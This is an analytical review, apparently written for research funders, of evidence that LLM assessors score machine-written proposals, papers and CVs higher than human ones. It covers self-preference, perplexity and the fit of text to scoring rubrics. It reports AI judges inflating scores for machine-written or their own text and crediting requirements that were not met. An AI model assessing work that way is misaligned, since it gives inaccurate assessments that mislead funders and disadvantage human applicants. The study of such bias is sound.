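If these percentages are ratios, the machine-written versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places on average. They took more if the percentages are differences in percentage points, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere.

An LLM would probably have more than wording to judge in grant applications. Half of the human summaries in the study were 50 words or shorter, and each candidate in the simulation competed against another version of the same CV. Two grant applications usually propose different research, so a modest preference for one style would often be too small to change their order unless their scores were already close.

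### Scientific papers

*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review by having LLMs review scientific papers written by people and by LLMs. All three reviewer models gave the machine-written papers higher scores than matched human papers, and accepted more of them. When the reviewer was GPT-5.5, a much newer model than those in the CV study, human papers won 19% of their head-to-head comparisons.

The researchers then selected the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewers had favoured the machine-written paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. Two people judged each pair. They thought the human paper was better in 17 of the 30 judgements and the machine-written one in 10, and called the other three ties. The 17 to 10 majority could easily be chance, but if the 0.8-point gap had reflected quality, people should have favoured the machine-written papers fairly clearly.

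This is evidence that LLMs prefer machine-written text, though the human check covers only the most extreme cases. By choosing the pairs with the largest gaps, the researchers probably also chose those where the LLMs had made the largest mistakes. People might agree with the LLMs more often on a random sample. And since LLMs wrote the papers, the reviewers may have favoured the papers' content as well as their prose.

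Using data on LLM use in peer review, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. LLM-assisted reviews showed no special leniency towards LLM-assisted papers once the researchers accounted for the papers' quality. They had seemed to at first because they were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones.

Suppose, for example, that ordinary reviews give strong papers a 7 and weak ones a 4, while LLM-assisted reviews give them a 7 and a 5, whoever wrote them. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers are weak, they score 0.8 points higher on average in LLM-assisted reviews than in ordinary ones. If only 40% of the other papers are weak, the other papers score just 0.4 points higher. LLM-assisted papers therefore gain an extra 0.4 points without any preference for machine-written text. A narrower range of scores can thus look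 like such a preference when the machine-written texts are worse, although it can also hide a real one.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) provides further evidence that LLMs are lenient towards weaker papers. LLMs gave 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences an average score of 6.86, while human reviewers gave them 5.70. The difference was smaller for papers that the human reviewers had rated highly. The comparison doesn't separate machine-written papers from human-written ones, so it doesn't show whether LLMs favour machine-written text.

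Leniency towards weak work can't explain all the other results, though. It can narrow the gap between a better text and a worse one, but it shouldn't make an LLM prefer the worse one. In the product experiment, LLMs usually chose the machine-written description, although people usually chose the human one. In the CV study, LLMs also chose their own summaries in cases where people preferred the human version.

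The results for scientific papers may also differ because AI was used differently. In *LLM-REVal*'s simulation the LLM was the reviewer, whereas *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* mostly concerns people who had help from an LLM and could overrule it. This difference seems to matter for metareviews, the summaries that conferences use to decide on a paper. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* reports that, given the same reviewer scores, metareviews written with an LLM's help were more likely than human ones to recommend acceptance, while those written entirely by an LLM tended to be harsher. So the lack of special treatment in LLM-assisted reviews is only weak reassurance for a funder that plans to let an LLM score applications on its own.

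## Evidence from research proposals

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how LLM assessors treat research proposals, using one-page plans in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. Human reviewers thought the human-written and machine-written plans were equally good on average, but two LLMs scored the machine-written ones almost a point higher on a five-point scale. The experiment was small, and other studies of proposals do little to confirm or contradict it, mostly because they had too few human-written proposals or none.

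### Plans for eight physics projects

Each project began with a title, background and goal that a researcher had written without AI. The projects ranged from predicting the debris left by laser machining to finding galaxies whose central black holes have recently brightened or faded. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a plan. A student from outside the field gave the same starting material to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, using a fixed prompt, and kept each model's first answer. This produced 32 plans, eight by people and 24 by LLMs. The instructions were to give no more than five steps, with a time for each, in under 300 words.

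Four faculty members or senior postdocs scored every plan from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, without knowing who had written it. They weren't necessarily experts on each topic, which is also true of many grant panels. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the same plans with the same rubric.

| Assessor | Machine-written plans | Human plans | Gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
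| Human reviewers | 3.51 | 3.52 | −0.01 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The excess gap is about 0.9 for both models. The LLMs and the reviewers gave the human plans nearly the same scores, so almost all of their disagreement was about the machine-written plans. A narrow range of LLM scores can't have obscured much here either, because the reviewers saw practically no difference in quality between the two groups for it to shrink.

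The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the LLMs preferred the machine-written plans in all eight. Because the LLMs' preference held in every project, it can't be the result of one unusual project distorting an average.

The LLMs also ranked the machine-written plans differently from the reviewers. The reviewers gave DeepSeek's plans an average score of 3.74, Claude's 3.52 and ChatGPT's 3.25. Both LLMs ranked ChatGPT's plans first, although the reviewers ranked them last, below the human ones. For ChatGPT's plans alone, the excess gap is 1.31 with Opus 4.8 as the assessor and 1.46 with ChatGPT Pro. For Claude's and DeepSeek's plans, it is between 0.66 and 0.72. An applicant's gain from using AI may therefore depend on which model they use.

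### The gap by criterion

Liu and colleagues also report average scores for each criterion, from which one can calculate the excess gaps, rounding only at the end.

| Criterion | Reviewers' gap | Opus 4.8's gap | ChatGPT Pro's gap | Opus 4.8's excess gap | ChatGPT Pro's excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 0.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Methods | −0.26 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
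| Resources and tools | 0.17 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The excess gap is smallest for feasibility, although the paper describes the LLMs' preference as weakest for methods. Their raw gap for methods was fairly small, but the reviewers preferred the human plans on that criterion, so the excess gap for methods is large.

This breakdown weakens the argument that LLMs are simply rewarding clear writing. If both LLMs had agreed with the reviewers about clarity, the overall excess gap would still be 0.63 for Opus 4.8 and 0.68 for ChatGPT Pro. The true preference on clarity may also be larger than the table shows, because many machine-written plans received the maximum clarity score and could not score higher. ChatGPT Pro gave that score to every plan by ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

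A better defence of the LLMs is that they may have followed the rubric more literally than the reviewers did. For example, a plan has to address risks and contingencies to get top marks for feasibility. Liu and colleagues reproduce all four plans for a project on whether certain fields could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. ChatGPT's plan lasts 20 months and includes a fallback in case the theory proves unstable. The human plan covers a 12-to-16-week internship and has no fallback. An assessor who applied the rubric line by line might prefer ChatGPT's plan for its content, regardless of its prose. However, the reviewers had the same rubric and still preferred the human plan.

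So the excess gap in this experiment covers the whole plan, including the choice of methods and the timetable, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from wording. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) separated style from content in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* and found that LLM judges' scores for a research idea shifted when only its style changed.

### Whether the assessors knew who wrote what

Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro correctly classified all 32 plans as human or machine-written. The human reviewers were right about 79% of the machine-written plans and 72% of the human ones. Both LLMs saw all the plans together, which probably helped, since they could compare each human plan with three machine-written plans for the same project. They might do worse with a single application.

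The LLMs scored the plans and judged their authorship in the same pass, so the question about authorship might have influenced the scores. To check, Liu and colleagues had another OpenAI system, Codex 5.5 Pro, score all the plans before it was asked who wrote them. It gave the machine-written plans 4.51 and the human ones 3.50, a gap just as large. Changing the order of the plans made no significant difference either.

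A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the machine-written plans 4.24 and the human ones 3.72. The paper reports that all four AI assessors favoured machine-written plans by roughly a point, but Sonnet's gap was about half that. Sonnet was also worse at spotting machine-written plans, recognising 67% of them. Models may favour machine-written text more when they can recognise it, but Sonnet differs from the larger models in many other ways, and one model is too few to tell.

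Self-preference can't explain much of the gap. Opus 4.8 scored ChatGPT's plans 0.38 points above Claude's, and ChatGPT Pro scored them 0.50 points above. Each model was therefore slightly more favourable to its own vendor's plans than the other model was, but the 0.12-point difference is much smaller than the excess gap of 0.9 and could easily be chance. The plans came from older models than the assessors, so the experiment tests preference for a vendor's style more than preference for a model's own output.

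A bigger concern is that the human reviewers guessed who had written each plan before they scored it. If they marked down plans that they suspected of being machine-written, the excess gap is overstated. They suspected 79% of the machine-written plans and 28% of the human ones, so taking 0.3 points off every suspected plan would have lowered the machine-written average by about 0.15 points more than the human one. Without that penalty, the excess gap for Opus 4.8 would be 0.74 instead of 0.89. To explain the whole gap, the penalty would have to be about 1.75 points, which seems far too large on a five-point scale.

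### How far the result might extend

Eight projects are enough to show that these LLMs disagreed with these reviewers, but not that the two kinds of plan were equally good. The reviewers' scores for the human plans had a standard deviation of 0.59, so their average has a standard error of about 0.2. One human plan, on the surroundings of merging black holes, scored only 2.4, and without it the human average would rise from 3.52 to about 3.68.

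The four reviewers often disagreed. All four had co-written the paper, so they knew what the experiment was about, and they may have recognised some of their colleagues' work even with the names removed. One clue they used was a mention of a telescope or survey that pointed to a particular institute. A funder would get a more reliable comparison from outside reviewers who didn't know the purpose of the study.

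Early-career researchers wrote the human plans, and they may write weaker proposals than experienced grant holders. The other plans came from mid-2025 LLMs, and Liu and colleagues let the students use whichever version they had access to. Newer models would probably write better plans, which both reviewers and LLM assessors might rate higher. Nobody revised the LLMs' plans, whereas a real applicant would probably correct an unrealistic timetable. ChatGPT lightly corrected the human plans, which may have narrowed the gap between them and the LLMs' plans.

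The biggest difference from a real application is length. A page of planning contains no budget or track record. People had supplied the idea for every plan, and the rubric didn't cover its novelty. With more substance to judge, an LLM might be less influenced by the features that separate these plans. *LLM-REVal* provides weak evidence for this, since its three LLM reviewers scored full machine-written papers only 0.14 to 0.33 points above human ones on a ten-point scale. However, those gaps aren't adjusted for quality. If the machine-written papers were worse than the human ones, as the small human check suggests some were, the excess gap would be larger.

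*LLM-REVal* also had an LLM polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. Their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the LLM had rewritten 40% of the text. The simulated conference accepted papers that scored 6 or more, so an increase of that size could get a borderline paper accepted. It is unclear how much of the increase human reviewers would have thought the papers deserved.

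### The correlation of −0.95

Liu and colleagues report that machine-written plans had their largest advantage over human plans where the human plan was weak, and did worse where it was strong. Based on the reviewers' scores, the correlation between the quality of the human plan and the machine-written plan's advantage was −0.95 across the eight projects.

Much of this result about who is at risk is arithmetic. If H is the score of a project's human-written plan and M is the average score of its machine-written plans, the paper compares H with M − H, so H appears on both sides. If M were 3.5 for every project, a human-written plan that scored 2.5 would have a gap of 1, and one that scored 4.5 would have a gap of −1. The correlation would be exactly −1, even though M was the same for every project.

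If M varies but has no relationship to H, the expected correlation is

−s(H) / √(s(H)² + s(M)²),

where s is the standard deviation across projects. For the human plans, s(H) is 0.59. The paper doesn't give s(M), but it does give the standard deviation for each of the three models' plans, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.52. If the three models' scores vary independently, s(M) is about 0.27 and the formula gives −0.91. If they rise and fall together, s(M) is about 0.47 and the formula gives −0.78. The reported −0.95 is only a little stronger than this, and with eight projects the difference could easily be chance.

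Scoring errors add to the problem. If reviewers happen to be too harsh on one human plan, its score falls and its gap grows by the same amount, which strengthens the correlation even though the plan itself is no worse.

The correlation therefore doesn't show that good writers are safe from a preference for machine text. It was almost the same (−0.96) with the LLMs' own scores, yet the LLMs preferred the machine-written plans even in the projects with the best human plans. A better test would compare the excess gap with ratings of the human plans by a separate group of reviewers.

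### A clinical trial proposal

Hauptman, Copley and colleagues (2026) tested longer proposals in *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*. They asked ten LLMs to each write a seven-page proposal to study ultraviolet treatment for psoriasis in patients with different skin pigmentation. Six physicians and the ten LLMs then scored the accuracy and comprehensiveness of these proposals, and of one written by a person, from 1 to 5.

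The physicians gave the machine-written proposals average scores of about 2.7 for accuracy and 2.5 for comprehensiveness. All six gave the human-written proposal full marks for both. On average, the LLMs' scores were 1.9 points higher than the physicians'.

General leniency could produce this result, even though it looks like a larger bias than in the physics experiment. Suppose an LLM adds 1.9 points to every proposal. The machine-written average for accuracy rises from 2.7 to 4.6, but the human proposal already has a 5 and can't go any higher. The excess gap would be 1.9, even though the LLM did not favour machine-written text. Leniency is also plausible because, according to Hauptman and colleagues, the LLMs failed to detect that entire sections were missing.

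Seven of the ten models gave their own proposals full marks on both criteria. This is weak evidence of self-preference, because every model also gave full marks to the proposals by ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1.

The physicians' scores also have problems. The physicians read only one human proposal, and they read it last. Hauptman and colleagues think that they would have scored the machine-written ones more harshly if they had seen the human one first. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that LLMs, which roughly match people on a one-page plan, would also match them on a full proposal. The human proposal took more than ten working days to write, and the physicians checked the facts and references in every proposal.

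### Experiments with only machine-written proposals

*FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) may seem to contradict the physics result. It tests a system that writes full grant proposals from a short research summary. The system ran with three LLMs on ten topics in AI and computing, using the template of China's main natural science funder. The same three LLMs then judged all the proposals against a 78-item rubric. The table shows the average share of the available points.

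| Judge | Proposals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proposals by GPT-5.5 | Proposals by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 48.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.2% | 52.6% | 71.2% |

The paper concludes that there was no systematic self-preference, and the figures support this. All three judges, including GPT-5.5 itself, put Claude's proposals first and GPT-5.5's last. The judges also scored their own proposals 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points lower than expected, given how generous each judge was and how well each writer did overall.

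However, *FundingClaw* had no human-written proposals for comparison, because real applications are confidential, so it can't show whether the judges prefer machine-written text. If all three judges scored every machine-written proposal 10 percentage points too high, every number in the table would be 10 points higher, but there would still be no sign of self-preference. The result is compatible with the physics experiment, in which the LLMs favoured machine-written plans largely regardless of which company's model had written them.

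Experienced applicants and reviewers also scored some of the system's proposals, and the paper reports that their scores agreed closely with the LLM judge's on most dimensions. This is weak evidence against overrating by the LLM, because the people marked six broad dimensions from 1 to 5 while the LLM used a long checklist. Similar percentages needn't mean that the two assessments were equally favourable.

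In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) checked for self-preference in a similar way, by measuring how much more highly each judge rated its own model family's proposals than the other judges did. For their main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the difference was negligible. They also compared LLM judges with two human experts on 50 machine-written proposals. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the best three LLMs' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. This is encouraging for a funder that wants to rank machine-written proposals against one another, but it doesn't show how the LLMs would rate human-written ones.

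Machine-written proposals may also be worse than human ones when an LLM chooses the idea as well as the wording. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents propose research using only literature published up to the end of 2025, and compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the AI proposals lower. The difference was smallest for presentation and largest for the expected chance of success. The comparison somewhat favours the human ideas, since they had already led to papers. But if the pattern holds for grant applications, an assessor that gives too much credit for presentation would reward fully AI-generated proposals for their relative strength and could miss their main weakness, which is a lower expected chance of success.

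## Why a language model may score machine-written text higher

The LLMs in the physics experiment overrated machine-written plans by about 0.9 points relative to the human reviewers, but the experiment doesn't show why. Researchers have suggested several causes, mostly based on experiments with chatbot answers, news summaries and computer code, and more than one may apply. The cause matters to applicants who write without AI. They can add a missing paragraph if an LLM gives higher scores to plans that cover every item in the rubric, but if it favours wording it can easily predict, there may be little they can do short of using an LLM themselves.

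### Familiar wording

An LLM may prefer text that it finds predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to each word just before it appeared. For a text of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Here are two invented four-word sentences. (Real models use tokens, which may be parts of words.)

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
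|---|---|---|---|
| The galaxies will brighten | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1/64 | 2.8 |
| The blobs will flicker | 0.5, 0.01, 0.25, 0.02 | 1/40,000 | 14.1 |

The model was about as uncertain in the first sentence as if it had been choosing between three equally likely words each time, compared with about 14 in the second. Some human reviewers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues took jargon such as "blobs" as a sign that a person had written the plan.

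Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), it averaged 30.2 under GPT-2, an early LLM, compared with 40.0 for human text, although the two groups overlapped considerably. The machine-written text was also harder to compress, possibly because it used a wider vocabulary, so predictable text needn't be repetitive. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compared stories based on film images and also found higher perplexity in the human ones, under every model used to measure it.

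The difference also appears when the two models come from different companies. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used an Alibaba model to measure the perplexity of passages written by people and by Meta's Llama 2. Llama's passages had lower perplexity in all 12 collections. In one collection of scientific texts, the averages were 10.3 for Llama's passages and 14.5 for people's. A preference for familiar wording could therefore benefit machine-written applications even when different companies' models write and assess them.

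Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity explains self-preference. They used a public collection of 33,000 chatbot conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models they tested. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

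The researchers then measured how six open models' choices between two answers varied with the answers' relative perplexity. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and several Llama models did the same in a follow-up test. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Self-preference might therefore be a side effect of favouring low-perplexity text, since a model's own answers tend to be the ones it finds most predictable.

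This is weaker evidence about grant applications than it may seem. LLMs had written all the answers, so the experiment didn't compare machine-written text with human text. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model whose bias most needed explaining. They found only a correlation, so the judges may have favoured low-perplexity answers because of something else those answers had in common.

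*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reports that an LLM's scores for short stories fell as perplexity rose on all 11 criteria, even originality and surprise, where one might expect unpredictable stories to do better. People rated human and machine-written stories about equally novel, at 3.03 and 3.18, while the LLM gave them 4.20 and 4.90. The gap in the LLM's ratings was therefore 0.55 larger than the gap in people's ratings. The same problem affects this study, because machine-written stories differ from human ones in many ways and the LLM may have been responding to any of them.

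If familiarity fully explained the preference, the preference would disappear between texts of equal perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this for self-preference. LLM judges checked answers against lists of yes-or-no requirements, and the researchers measured how often each judge marked an unmet requirement as met. They divided a judge's error rate for its own answers by its error rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

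Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the average ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for a test of following simple instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference on code. The matching was rough, though, because a judge's own answers could still have been the most predictable in that quarter.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. When an LLM compared answers in different languages, its preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. In a simple linear model, the difference in perplexity would account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. The LLM still preferred some languages over others when the difference in perplexity was the same.

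### Self-recognition

An LLM might also favour a text because it recognises the text as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and two other LLMs with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly over summaries written by people.

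The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%, and models that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, but on the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

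Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training may instead have simply made the models more decisive. A model that can hardly choose between two summaries will score close to 50% on both recognition and preference, while a decisive one can score much higher on both. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend, which would fit this explanation.

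Later studies did more to separate self-preference from differences in quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looked at coding problems where the judge's own answer was objectively worse. On average, the 11 judges chose their own answer between 40% and 68% of the time. These rates may not reflect bias, because a judge that couldn't tell which program worked and guessed would choose its own about half the time.

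Roytburg and colleagues allowed for this by using equally bad answers from other models as the baseline. When they reran the news-summary experiment with this baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the other models' poor summaries over their own by 18 to 23 percentage points. The samples were small (59 to 173 summaries each), and the researchers used GPT-5 to classify summaries as poor. On other tasks, some larger models clearly favoured their own answers. For example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

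Many LLMs are also bad at recognising their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written various texts, and most scored below 90%. A model that always answered "no" would score about 90% if each of the ten had written an equal share of the texts. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than chance.

The best recent evidence for self-recognition comes from Pombal and colleagues. On computer code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The causation may partly run the other way, if a judge is more likely to identify an answer as its own when it finds the answer convincing. The difference was smaller for medical advice (1.01 and 0.78), and for instruction following it could be due to chance.

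For grant applications, recognising that *some* LLM wrote a text may matter more than recognising which one. The two main LLM assessors in the physics experiment could recognise machine-written text perfectly, but it is hard to see why this would make them score it higher. In Haverals's experiment, AI models rated literary passages lower when a label said that an AI had written them. If LLM assessors respond to their own suspicions as they would to such a label, recognising machine-written applications should reduce the excess gap.

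### Shared training

Companies usually tune their chatbots on people's ratings of different answers, so that the models produce more of what raters like. If raters at different companies like similar things, such as tidy structure and a confident tone, the companies' models may learn to write in a similar style, and may also score that style higher when they act as judges. This could explain why LLMs from different vendors tend to favour the same machine-written texts, even if none of them identifies the author.

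*Beyond the Surface* provides some support. Training two different LLMs on the same data made both less biased towards their own answers, presumably because their preferences became more similar. Rewriting all the answers in one style also reduced the bias. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 when another model rewrote its answers and the competing model's in an "attractive" style. Neither change would necessarily help a human applicant. If LLMs become more alike, they may stop favouring their own answers over each other's but still favour machine-written text over human text.

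*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work which found that LLM judges favour other models that behave like them. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that LLMs agreed with one another more than with human reviewers about old Swedish grant proposals. People wrote those proposals before chatbots existed, so the models seem to share some preferences that aren't specific to machine-written text. However, human reviewers also disagree among themselves, so any assessor would find it hard to match them.

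One reason may be that language models tend to write in a positive tone and also give higher scores to text that has one. *LLM-REVal* matched papers about the limitations or risks of AI with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same score from human reviewers. LLMs from three companies scored the papers about limitations or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower on a ten-point scale. Human-written papers with more negative keywords received lower scores, while machine-written papers with more of them received higher scores and stayed positive in tone. The researchers suspect that tuning makes LLMs favour positive text. If so, a person who writes frankly about what might go wrong could lose marks that a machine-written application on the same topic would keep.

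Self-preference can appear before a model is tuned on human ratings, so shared training of this kind may not fully explain it. In *Beyond the Surface*, the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own answers by 25.6 points in one comparison, and the tuned version by only 0.2. Any shared taste may therefore come partly from the text that models learn from before that tuning.

The other problem is that a model that had perfectly learned people's taste would agree with them, leaving no excess gap. People do share some of LLMs' preferences. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that an LLM had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, though some found the human originals more trustworthy. For tuning to explain an excess gap, it would have to exaggerate this taste, or the people who rated chatbot answers would have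 to be easier to impress than grant reviewers. Both are plausible, and comparing how ordinary readers, experts and LLMs judge the same proposals would help test both.

### Fit to the rubric

LLMs are good at covering every item in a set of instructions. If an LLM assessor checks for the same items, machine-written text will score well even if what it says about some of them is generic or unrealistic.

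The physics experiment shows how this might happen. The rubric gave full marks only to plans that had coherent phases, specified their datasets, software and computing needs, and addressed risks. The clues that the LLM assessors listed for identifying machine-written plans included a uniform five-phase structure, exhaustive lists of tools, timelines in round numbers of months and a boilerplate step on risk. Some of these features were close to what the rubric rewarded. The human plans were more likely to cite specific papers or give exact values, such as the energy range of a laser pulse. Those details can show that a researcher has thought about a project, but a rubric may have no separate item for them.

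The human reviewers noticed many of the same features but often saw them as faults, complaining of irrelevant tools and unrealistic timelines. An expert reading "three months for data analysis" may ask whether that is enough time, while a less careful assessor may only check that the plan includes a timeline.

The story experiment suggests that LLMs give more weight to detail than people do. The LLM's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, while people's depended more on qualities such as novelty, surprise and value. If LLM assessors also score detailed proposals higher, that would favour machine-written text, because LLMs can easily produce plausible detail.

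AI assistance also makes texts more alike in structure, as Inoshita and colleagues found with students' essays. If the shared structure suits the rubric, nearly everyone who uses AI benefits, and applicants who organise their work unusually are at a disadvantage.

One objection is that LLM judges make mistakes in favour of machine-written text even when the rubric leaves almost no room for interpretation. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, a computer could check many of the requirements, such as not using commas. Some judges were still over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed requirement as met when the answer was their own. Good coverage can't explain credit for a requirement that the text doesn't meet. However, the experiment tested whether LLMs prefer their own text to other LLMs' text. A similar experiment with human text would be more useful to funders.

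### Length and polish

Length is unlikely to explain most of the results on essays and proposals, although LLM judges often prefer longer answers and chatbots can be wordy. In the physics experiment, all writers had the same 300-word limit for the methods. In *LLM-REVal*, the machine-written papers were shorter than the human ones and still scored higher. The same was true of the student essays that GPT-5-mini revised.

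Not all LLM judges prefer longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four it tested did. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference grew with the length of the answer for code and medical advice, but not for following instructions. They suggest that longer answers are harder to judge. Length might matter more in full applications than in one-page plans, because an LLM has more chances to miss a mistake in a longer text.

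Polished prose is a more plausible explanation. LLMs penalise informal and non-native phrasing in essays, and chatbots rarely produce either. But correct grammar can't fully explain the preference, because ChatGPT had already corrected the human-written plans in the physics experiment.

Confident wording might explain some of the remaining preference for machine-written text. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers to sound more or less authoritative without changing the scientific content. LLM reviewers substantially preferred the high-confidence versions, and the points they raised also changed. Researchers often hedge for good reason. In the physics experiment, the LLM assessors listed a cautious, conditional approach, such as testing a method on simulations before using real data, among the signs of a human author.

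Human papers in *LLM-REVal* scored higher after an LLM polished them, but several other features of the papers also became more typical of LLMs, so it's unclear which change raised the scores. Polished text probably also has lower perplexity, which makes it hard to separate the effect of polish from that of familiarity.

### Telling the explanations apart

In the physics experiment, both LLM assessors favoured ChatGPT's plans. This is evidence against self-recognition and any other form of pure self-preference as the explanation, but not against familiarity or shared training, either of which could make an LLM favour text from another company's model.

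The scores for individual criteria are more informative. One can calculate a separate excess gap for each model's plans from the averages that Liu and colleagues report.

| Plans by | Clarity, Opus 4.8 | Clarity, ChatGPT Pro | Feasibility, Opus 4.8 | Feasibility, ChatGPT Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

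Both assessors overrated Claude's plans by about a point on clarity, but hardly at all on feasibility, which covers the timeline and risks. This suggests that they were more likely responding to something specific in the plans than giving a bonus to any text they recognised or found familiar, because such a bonus should have raised the feasibility scores too. Claude may have written less about risks than ChatGPT did, which would fit the rubric explanation. With only eight plans per model, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily be chance, but the difference between ChatGPT's and Claude's plans on feasibility is over a point for both assessors.

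Rubric fit does not easily explain the scores for methods, however. That criterion is whether the methods suit the scientific goal, which is difficult to satisfy by covering a list of items, yet the excess gap was large there too. Perhaps a confident description of a standard method is enough to get a high score from an LLM, in which case polish would also be part of the explanation.

The next table shows what each explanation predicts and how far researchers have tested it on proposals.

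| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence from research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | The gap disappears between texts of equal perplexity | Untested |
| Self-recognition | Each LLM mainly favours its own text | Little sign of this in the physics plans |
| Shared training | LLMs with different training disagree about machine-written text | Untested |
| Rubric fit | The gap shrinks if human proposals cover the same items | Indirect support from the feasibility scores |
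| Length | The gap disappears between texts of equal length | A large gap remained under a shared word limit |
| Polish | The gap shrinks if an LLM rewords human proposals | Style alone changed scores for research ideas, but full applications are untested |

Familiarity would be the easiest untested explanation to check. Liu and colleagues did not measure perplexity, but anyone with their 32 plans could calculate it using an open-weight model. If low-perplexity human plans scored almost as well as the machine-written ones, familiarity would become a much stronger explanation.

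## How well language models score real grant applications

LLMs tested on large sets of real grant applications agree only weakly with expert reviewers, although the experts don't agree much with one another either. These LLMs are not excellent judges of research, so a funder has less reason to tolerate any preference they may have for machine-written text.

### Agreement on UKRI applications

Thelwall and colleagues studied 2,267 applications from four calls in 2023, two by EPSRC and two by ESRC. UKRI shared them for research on how funding works, together with the reviewers' scores and the panel members' preliminary scores. The panels' final scores were not available. The researchers received only the sections on each project's vision and approach, which left out most of the application. The prompt still listed the team and the budget as criteria, so the LLMs had to judge them with hardly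 any information about either.

Gemma 3 27B did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.26 between its scores and the reviewers' average scores. Its correlation with single reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another.

| Call | Gemma and single reviewers | Between reviewers | Gemma and single panel members | Between panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
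| EPSRC 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

It would be a mistake to compare the 0.26 with the 0.24 and conclude that Gemma beat a human reviewer. An average of several reviewers is easier to predict than any one of them, because some of their individual quirks cancel out. If k reviewers correlate with each other at r, and another assessor correlates with each of them at c, then that assessor's correlation with their average is

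c / √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k).

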